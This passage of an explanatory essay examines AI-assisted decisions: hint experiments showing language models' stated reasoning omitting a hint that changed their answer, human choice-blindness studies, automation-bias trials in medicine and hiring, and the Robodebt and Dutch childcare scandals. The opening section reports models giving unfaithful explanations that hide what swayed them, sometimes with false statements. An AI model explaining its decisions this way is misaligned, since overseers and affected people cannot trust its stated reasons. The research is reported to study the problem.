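They also show that reasoning can influence the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, and gave it back to the model with the original question but without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely, so the reasoning was not just a story added afterwards. In another test, they sampled many responses to the same question. With the professor's hint, one small Google model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 tries. For hints in hidden labels or black squares, extra tries barely increased the small models' chance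 of mentioning the hint.

Most of these models were small, and the automated judge that checked for mentions of the hint was inaccurate. It caught only 31 per cent of real mentions, and 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only explanations that contained no hint words, and reached the same conclusions.

Their objection is a good reason not to call every omission a lie, but it doesn't help the mother much. A hint can influence the answer by steering the reasoning, while the reader sees only the reasoning. An explanation she can use may leave out a lot, but it has to include anything whose removal would have changed the decision. The hint tests count only cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, so removing the hint would usually have changed the decision. Some unfaithful explanations also contain falsehoods,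 such as the false statement the response about the Hohokam used to support its answer.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and when the researchers asked about position, nearly all of them denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. A language model that has learned from human writing what usually counts as a reason may explain its answers in a similar way.

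In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this effect *choice blindness*. In a 2012 experiment, they secretly reversed statements in a survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

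These experiments don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Many of the choices were trivial, and people are better at reporting their steps when they are consciously working through a problem. The caseworker probably knows that she called the school because of what the nurse said about Fridays, but she may not know whether the mother's accent affected her.

People and models differ more clearly in what happens after they explain a decision than in whether they can see their own reasons. The caseworker can remember what she told the mother, and her supervisor can ask why she treated the next family differently. Even a mistaken explanation can shape later choices. In a later study of choice blindness, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. A language model usually starts a new conversation without a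 record of the reasons it gave in the last one, unless someone has built software to store them and apply them to later cases.

A model's explanation is much easier to check than a caseworker's. An office can run the same referral through the model a hundred times with the eviction mentioned and a hundred times without it, then compare the results. It can't do that with a caseworker, who will remember the family.

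### Deriving the decision from stated conditions

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials in which the stated reasons determine the decision. The researchers first tested how much ordinary language models' decisions to reject a patient depended on the reasons they gave. They edited the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied, then ran the model again. The decision changed in only 27 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the system tested.

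Some of those failures may be less serious than they look. If a patient fails two requirements and the model mentions only one, the reason it gives is true, even though removing that one shouldn't change the decision. Other failures may come from faulty edits, since a language model made the edits and a doctor who checked a sample found about 80 per cent of them valid.

VERDICT separates reading the documents from making the decision. Suppose a trial accepts only patients with stage IV cancer who have not had a recent heart attack, and a patient's record lists her cancer as stage III and doesn't mention her heart.

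1. A language model turns the trial's requirements into logical conditions and looks for each one in the record. It finds the cancer stage but nothing about a heart attack.
2. A policy written in advance fills the gap, for instance by assuming that there was no heart attack. The system records that this is an assumption.
3. A *solver*, which is a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together, finds that the patient does not qualify.
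4. The solver then looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which here is a change to stage IV.
5. A language model puts the result into ordinary prose.

Steps 3 and 4 ensure that the explanation accurately reports how the system reached its decision from the encoded facts. The explanation is also a commitment, because the decision is certain to change if the condition in step 4 changes, and two patients with the same encoded facts get the same result. Ordinary models were less consistent. Even when the researchers had the missing-data policies applied to each requirement separately, the models reached the decision that the policies required in only 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

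The guarantee does not cover step 1. A misleading remark in the record could still sway how the language model reads it, and the solver would then reason correctly from a false entry. A doctor can compare that entry with the record, which is easier than searching three paragraphs of prose for an unmentioned influence. A language model also writes the final prose and could misstate what the solver found.

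The guarantee also doesn't show that the policies are good. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the official answer in 59 of 363 test cases. Only 10 of these disagreements came from misread requirements, while 31 arose because VERDICT and the official answers treated missing information differently. A solver can't determine whether to assume that a patient's heart is healthy when the record doesn't mention heart problems, because that depends on how bad it would be to enrol an unsuitable patient or turn away a suitable one.

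Clinical trials suit this method because the research team has already written down who may take part. A county using it for child protection would have to write its own conditions, such as an eviction in the past year. The system could then correctly report that the office would not have investigated a mother if she hadn't been evicted. She might accept that but say the eviction shouldn't count against her, because she had fled a violent partner. Someone at the county would have to decide whether she is right and, if she is, change the rule.

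## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

Offices usually leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes and supply the judgment it lacks. This works only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score, but court records can't show what the same judges would have done with different advice. In an experiment, researchers can give some people good advice and others bad advice or none, then compare their decisions.

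### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

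About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both systems showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

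The professionals followed the fair and generic systems equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who saw the fair system's advice favoured neither sex and those who saw the generic system's advice favoured men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices as much with advice as without it.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, because the system's advice shifted the professionals' choices slightly, and as a group they resisted a discriminatory shift no more than a fair one. But they did not follow the advice blindly. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant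 only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

Money may explain part of this. Most participants would have earned more by following either system completely than by making their own choices. Someone who rejected the generic system's advice out of fairness might have lost income, so the experiment tested willingness to pay for fairness as well as ability to notice bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. An employer that expects reviewers to prevent discrimination has to tell them how much predicted performance they may give up to do so.

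### Wrong advice about mammograms

Radiologists in another experiment followed advice much more closely. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results:

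| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the advice was wrong. The middle column shows accuracy with correct advice rather than with none, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that isolates the harm. Wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

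The made-up product was right about 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70 per cent. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 per cent correctly, worse than the advice they were supposed to check, and the very experienced rated about 71 per cent correctly. The very experienced group corrected some of the product's errors but made nearly as many where it was right.

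Automation bias also includes missing what a machine fails to flag. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader found 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them.

People may defer to human advisers in the same way. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Warnings don't reliably prevent this deference. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

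### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis, which may make the error harder to catch. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial of this problem with ChatGPT. The 44 participating physicians were recruited in Pakistan and had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model's advice. One group received the advice unaltered, while for the other group the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the six cases.

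The physicians who received the faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower on reasoning than those who received unaltered advice, who scored 84.9 per cent, according to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx. Their accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. The newsletter attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI advice. The trial therefore shows how much worse physicians do with bad advice than with good advice, but it did not test whether they would do better with no model.

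People also make some of the machine's mistakes without seeing its advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens, in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an AI assistant showed the doctor possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, it ran hidden from the doctor.

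When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who couldn't see it. Without the second group, the researchers might have blamed over-reliance for all of the matching errors. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so over-reliance may have been small or absent.

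The assistant also helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7 per cent longer. The comparison favoured the assistant, because doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. One author works for the company that makes it.

### Two trials of GPT-4

Ethan Goh and colleagues tested the effect of unaltered machine advice by giving 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All could use conventional digital resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on the same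 cases.

The physicians therefore gained little from access to a source that outperformed them. In Stanford HAI's *AI can improve medical diagnostic accuracy*, Goh says the result surprised the researchers. They suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test these explanations. An analysis of physicians' chat logs, described by Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, provides some evidence against the simplest version of the prompting explanation. It compared pasting in the whole case, copying parts of it, summarizing it and running short searches, and none was associated with higher scores.

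A second trial tested management decisions, which concern what to do for the patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes these decisions as balancing treatment, testing and risk, which makes them closer to practical judgment than diagnosis is. Researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on five cases with or without GPT-4, and scored their answers against standards that experts had agreed on. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2).

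Physicians who used GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Barone and colleagues note that the extra time could reflect useful deliberation or the burden of checking the model's answers. If it was deliberation, some of the improvement may have come from thinking longer, and asking physicians to slow down might have produced some of that gain without a model.

The two trials' confidence intervals overlap, so the results are consistent with GPT-4 giving a modest gain on both management and diagnosis, and don't establish that it helps only with management. Another system, Google's AMIE, did improve diagnosis. Barone and colleagues report that clinicians using it included the right disease among their top ten for 51.7 per cent of 302 published cases, compared with 44.4 per cent for clinicians using ordinary search tools.

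### A trial with real patients in Kenya

Physicians working on written cases may behave differently from those treating patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The patients were seen by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers an assistant that used GPT-4o. It analysed their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. The officers could ignore the signal.

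The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the assisted group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the difference was not statistically significant.

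The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic treated 23 per cent of the assisted group but 9 per cent of the other. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so the results make a benefit that large unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one. They estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

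The assistant improved the medical records. Family physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the assisted group's notes. But the officers could copy text from the assistant into those notes, so the improvement may not reflect better care.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red signal, and rated its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent. Yet the officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent, and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The physicians judged the officers' response unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

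The officers made too little use of good advice, the opposite of what happened with the mammograms. This may be one reason why the assistant had little or no effect on patients. Most of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed at least part of the advice, since only 232 had ignored it altogether. Some officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, such as a patient's comment about the cost of a drug, and the reviewers could easily have missed these.

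### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experiments from many fields. They compared each human-AI pair with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the pairs did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update with little human involvement, estimates the loss at 0.35 in experiments that also tested the AI alone.

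This is a demanding comparison, because a person working with a machine can do worse than the machine alone and still do better than the person alone. A hospital considering a tool for its doctors needs to know whether they will do better with it than they do now. The loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found matters more to an office that already has an accurate system and is adding a person to improve it.

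Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better than either member alone when the person was more accurate, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. An invented example shows how a pair can do worse than the AI alone even if the person is fairly good at spotting errors. In it, a system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor 80, accuracy rates taken from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers.

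If their errors are independent, both are right about 72 patients and both are wrong about 2. Only the doctor is right about 8, and only the system is right about 18. If the doctor always knew whom to believe, the pair would get 98 right. Suppose instead that, when they disagree, she keeps her own answer 90 per cent of the time if she is right and 60 per cent of the time if the system is right. The table also shows the results with the two accuracy rates reversed.

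| Correct diagnoses per 100 patients | Doctor 80, system 90 | Doctor 90, system 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 72 | 72 |
| Only the doctor is right, and she keeps her answer | 7.2 of 8 | 16.2 of 18 |
| Only the system is right, and she accepts its answer | 7.2 of 18 | 3.2 of 8 |
| The pair | 86.4 | 91.4 |
| The better member alone | 90 | 90 |

The doctor is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both columns. In the first, she rejects too many correct answers, because the system is right in most of their disagreements. In the second, the same habit does little harm. She could improve the first result by accepting more advice, but she would then catch fewer of the system's mistakes unless she also got better at spotting them.

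The ability to spot errors depends partly on the task. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers detected at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no higher. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8 per cent of examinations when software marked possible growths, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

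Sánchez suggests that machine advice helps more when it is easy to check. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it again, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though it fits both the screening results and the first GPT-4 trial. If it is correct, the caseworker could benefit more from software that points to a passage in the file than from software that tells her what to do.

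Useful advice may still weaken people's own skills over time. After four Polish centres introduced colonoscopy software, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study compared only the three months before and after the introduction, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they also became less able to notice growths the software missed.

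### Remedies and their costs

One way to reduce reliance on wrong advice is to have people decide before they see the advice, so they have their own answer to compare with it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in a task about healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested two other ways of making people think first, which were delaying the advice and showing it only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought.

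Deciding before seeing a machine's advice can also make people less open to it. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading were less likely to agree with an AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The clinical officers in Kenya already made too little use of good advice, and this remedy could lead them to use even less.

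Reading a case before seeing the AI's output doesn't guarantee a careful second reading either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who read mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their answers. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. But when they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

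Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people solving mazes relied less on wrong advice when an explanation saved them enough effort in checking the route. A three-paragraph account of a family's history does little to make checking easier unless each claim links to the record it came from.

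The professionals in the European experiment asked for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Feedback can teach people when a system fails, but they may overreact to its errors. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. A running record of how often the reviewer and the system were each right when they disagreed would therefore be more useful feedback than a few vivid failures, but an office can compile one only for decisions whose outcomes it eventually learns.

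Training has the weakest evidence. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice even after 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Training is also expensive if staff have to repeat it whenever a new model fails in new ways.

### Planted errors and small stakes

In the mammogram experiment, 30 per cent of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than in systems that clinics use. A more reliable system would mislead people less often, but people might also check it less carefully, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller. The problem also occurs in real care. In one study described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted mistaken computer readings of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

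Participants also had little to lose. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment earned about 4 to 6 euros on average, and none of them had to face a rejected applicant. People with more at stake might check the advice more carefully, or might follow it to protect themselves from blame, as judges in Kentucky may have done. Most of these experiments were too short for participants to learn a system's weaknesses or become careless after months of good advice.

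Most of these experiments left out the main reason for involving a person, which is that the person may know something the machine doesn't. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its systems only information that the professionals also had. In interviews, the professionals said they could add most by assessing an applicant's particular situation, but in the experiment they had only six characteristics to assess. It tested whether they could correct a machine's use of shared information. The experiments that used written medical cases had much the same limit.

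The caseworker in the invented case heard the nurse mention the uncle, while the software received only the form. Researchers could test whether caseworkers still use such extra information when they see a score. They would play the whole call to a group of caseworkers and show half of them a low risk score based on the form alone. If fewer caseworkers in that half asked about the Friday visits, the score would have kept some of them from using information the software lacked.

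## Records and public inquiries from systems in use

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff wrong risk scores for real children, and the county's records show how they responded. No county would knowingly do this as an experiment. In two larger failures, the Australian and Dutch governments, relying on computer systems, wrongly pursued large numbers of people for money. The records of these failures became public through official inquiries, which questioned the ministers and civil servants in charge.

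### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A call screener in Allegheny talks to the caller and can also open the county records that the software uses to calculate the family's score. In the tool's first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal made an investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed to close the report. Regardless of the score, the law requires an investigation when a caller alleges bodily injury or sexual abuse.

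The fault was that the database queries supplying the live tool sometimes returned a zero where the records contained something else, so the calculation could leave out part of a family's history. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen, in 11,802 reports where the screener had a choice.

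Screeners often made the right correction. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. When a family should have had a mandatory flag, a displayed score more than 12 points too low made little difference to whether screeners investigated. They were also more willing to override a mandatory flag when it was a mistake. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with a mandatory flag but 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake, and overrode the other 43 per cent, each time with a supervisor's approval.

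Screeners who ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern, because families whose scores were too low had more worrying records. Some may have ignored it, but as a group they used the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 per cent of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 58 per cent, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. Automation bias would have led them to miss many of the families whose scores were far too low, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of this among the families at highest risk.

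The visits that followed also support the screeners' decisions. Among investigated families in the same range of displayed scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for only 15 per cent of the others. The social workers belonged to the same system as the screeners and may have relied on the same records, so their decisions aren't an independent check. The screeners were less successful with overstated scores, where their corrections were clear only at the top of the scale.

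These results are the best evidence from real decisions that people can notice what a score misses. However, the screeners probably often noticed information that the software should have had. They could open the correct records as well as listen to the caller, and the study can't show which source they relied on. It is therefore weaker evidence that a screener would pick up something no record contains, such as a remark about an uncle's Friday visits.

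The conditions were also favourable. The staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and people hired later may not have that habit. The tool displayed a number without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have either exposed the fault or discouraged staff from checking the original data. A language model that received the mistaken zeros would write a coherent account of a family with no history, and a busy screener might find that harder to doubt than a number alone.

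### Whether staff narrowed the racial gap

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and found that the screeners treated Black and white children more alike. The county then told the researchers that it used different data and different exclusions for its own analysis, and that the variable they had used to identify children contained errors. They repeated the work with the county's new data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, published both sets of results:

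| | Original data | County's new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black / white children investigated | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool: Black / white children investigated | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Gap | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about the gap held, but the one about accuracy reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either the tool or the staff were more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair to the staff, because it is like judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing". The staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

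The tool "alone" is a hypothetical system that investigates every child above a chosen score. In the new data, it would have investigated about 59 per cent of the Black and white children, while the staff investigated about 47 per cent. As with the bail studies, part of the difference could come from the threshold rather than the ranking. The threshold probably doesn't explain all of it, though, because the mandatory flags covered only 27 per cent of these children and still had a gap of 11.7 points, wider than the staff's.

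According to the new data, the staff's own gap was 7.8 points before the tool arrived and 7.1 points afterwards. They used the score without adopting its disparity, so the tool had not opened a gap in practice for them to close.

A narrower gap is an improvement if the county's records exaggerate the danger to Black children, for instance because agencies have watched their families more closely. If the children with high scores are in more danger, the narrower gap may leave some of them unprotected. The data on investigations can't show which is true. Scores can also correct workers' judgments. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The researchers suggest that the score gave workers a better benchmark than a stereotype.

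### How averaging creates a debt

Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, was designed to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they reported. Its central calculation was a division by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and the scheme used no learned model.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight until the end of June. She has no earnings while on the benefit and correctly reports this. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

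1. The tax office's records show that she earned A$26,000 that year.
2. The software divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.
3. At A$1,000 a fortnight, her benefit should have fallen by 50 per cent of A$900, or A$450.
4. Over the 13 fortnights on benefits, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Her real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
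| Earnings the average assigned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit the average would allow | Not relevant | A$150 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt equal to three-quarters of everything she received. Another woman who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, and hid it during the same 13 fortnights on benefits, would owe A$5,850. Their yearly totals are identical, so no computer could tell the two women apart from that figure alone, and someone would have to look at their payslips.

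The department left recipients to disprove the inference that they had under-reported their income. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system invited them to provide evidence, and the agency demanded repayment if they couldn't. The cases went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a recipient might need payslips from an employer that had since closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen and, for some periods, did not include a telephone number.

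Officials had used averages before Robodebt, but the later inquiry, quoted in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, found that they did so "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and with other information that made the answer more reliable. Under Robodebt, a debt could be based on the average without that other information. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out in The Conversation that steady earnings are an especially poor assumption for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

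The software did the division correctly, but people had decided that the average was good enough to justify demanding money, and that the person with the fewest resources should have to disprove it. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the inquiry's description of the result, that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The demands were disproportionate because the possibility of a debt justified only asking a question.

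### Who knew, and who answered

A royal commission is the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. It also sent a sealed chapter on six people to the anti-corruption commission, which published its findings in a 2026 report.

Those findings describe how a legal warning failed to reach the cabinet. In 2014, the Department of Social Services obtained legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, sent the minister, Scott Morrison, a brief on the plan. The Royal Commission found that the brief referred to a need to change the law, and that he understood this. He authorized further work on the plan. In March, a cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither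 the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017. According to the Royal Commission, Social Services gave his office the 2014 advice, along with newer, incorrect advice that a lawyer had written under pressure, and falsely explained that the plan had changed since 2014. In April 2017, he concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law. Meanwhile, Community Legal Centres Australia reports, tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful.

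Deciding who should answer for this took much longer. In 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the six people. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent delegate reopened the matter. In 2026, the commission concluded that two former officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services during the preparation of the cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission found that the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had led Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

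That conclusion doesn't mean the four handled the scheme well, because corrupt conduct is narrower than poor judgment. The commission also referred nobody for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence and key admissions from its own investigation could not be used in a criminal court. Inquiries like this one can compel people to give their reasons, but the rules that protect those people can then make punishment harder. This difference in how the law treats answerability and accountability is part of the reason people had to explain themselves in this case but were not referred for prosecution.

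The government, rather than any individual, paid. It cancelled or refunded the debts, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized in June 2020, according to APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million in a first class action. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, adding A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 claimants have registered, according to The New Daily (2026), so the average is roughly A$3,800 each. Claimants who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

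### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch system also involved estimates, but parents made them. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) explains that the tax office paid childcare benefits in advance, so parents had to estimate their income without knowing exactly what counted as income. The office later compared the payments with what each family should have received and reclaimed the difference, or sometimes the full amount.

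The Dutch tax office used a risk model to help choose which families to investigate. Developers had trained it on earlier applications, and it scored new ones on how likely they were to be incorrect. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation for the scores. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the tax office's risk models had singled out single mothers and ethnically diverse parents. NL Times quotes the inquiry as saying that this "was no coincidence" but followed from how the office selected cases.

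An all-or-nothing rule, not the risk score, determined how much a family had to repay. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,500 and the benefit covers 80 per cent, or €10,000. The parents must pay the other €2,500 but have proof of paying only €2,000. If the office counted only the €12,000 of proven costs, the benefit would be €9,600 and the parents would owe €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they owe the full €10,000, 25 times as much. NL Times reports that even a typing error in a child's date of birth could cost a family the whole benefit.

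The model affected which families suffered, but the rule caused most of the damage to each one. If the office had chosen families at random but kept the rule, the parents in the example would still have faced a demand for €10,000 whenever it picked them. If it had kept the biased model but reclaimed money in proportion, the same groups would still have faced more checks, which is unfair in itself, but this family would have owed €400.

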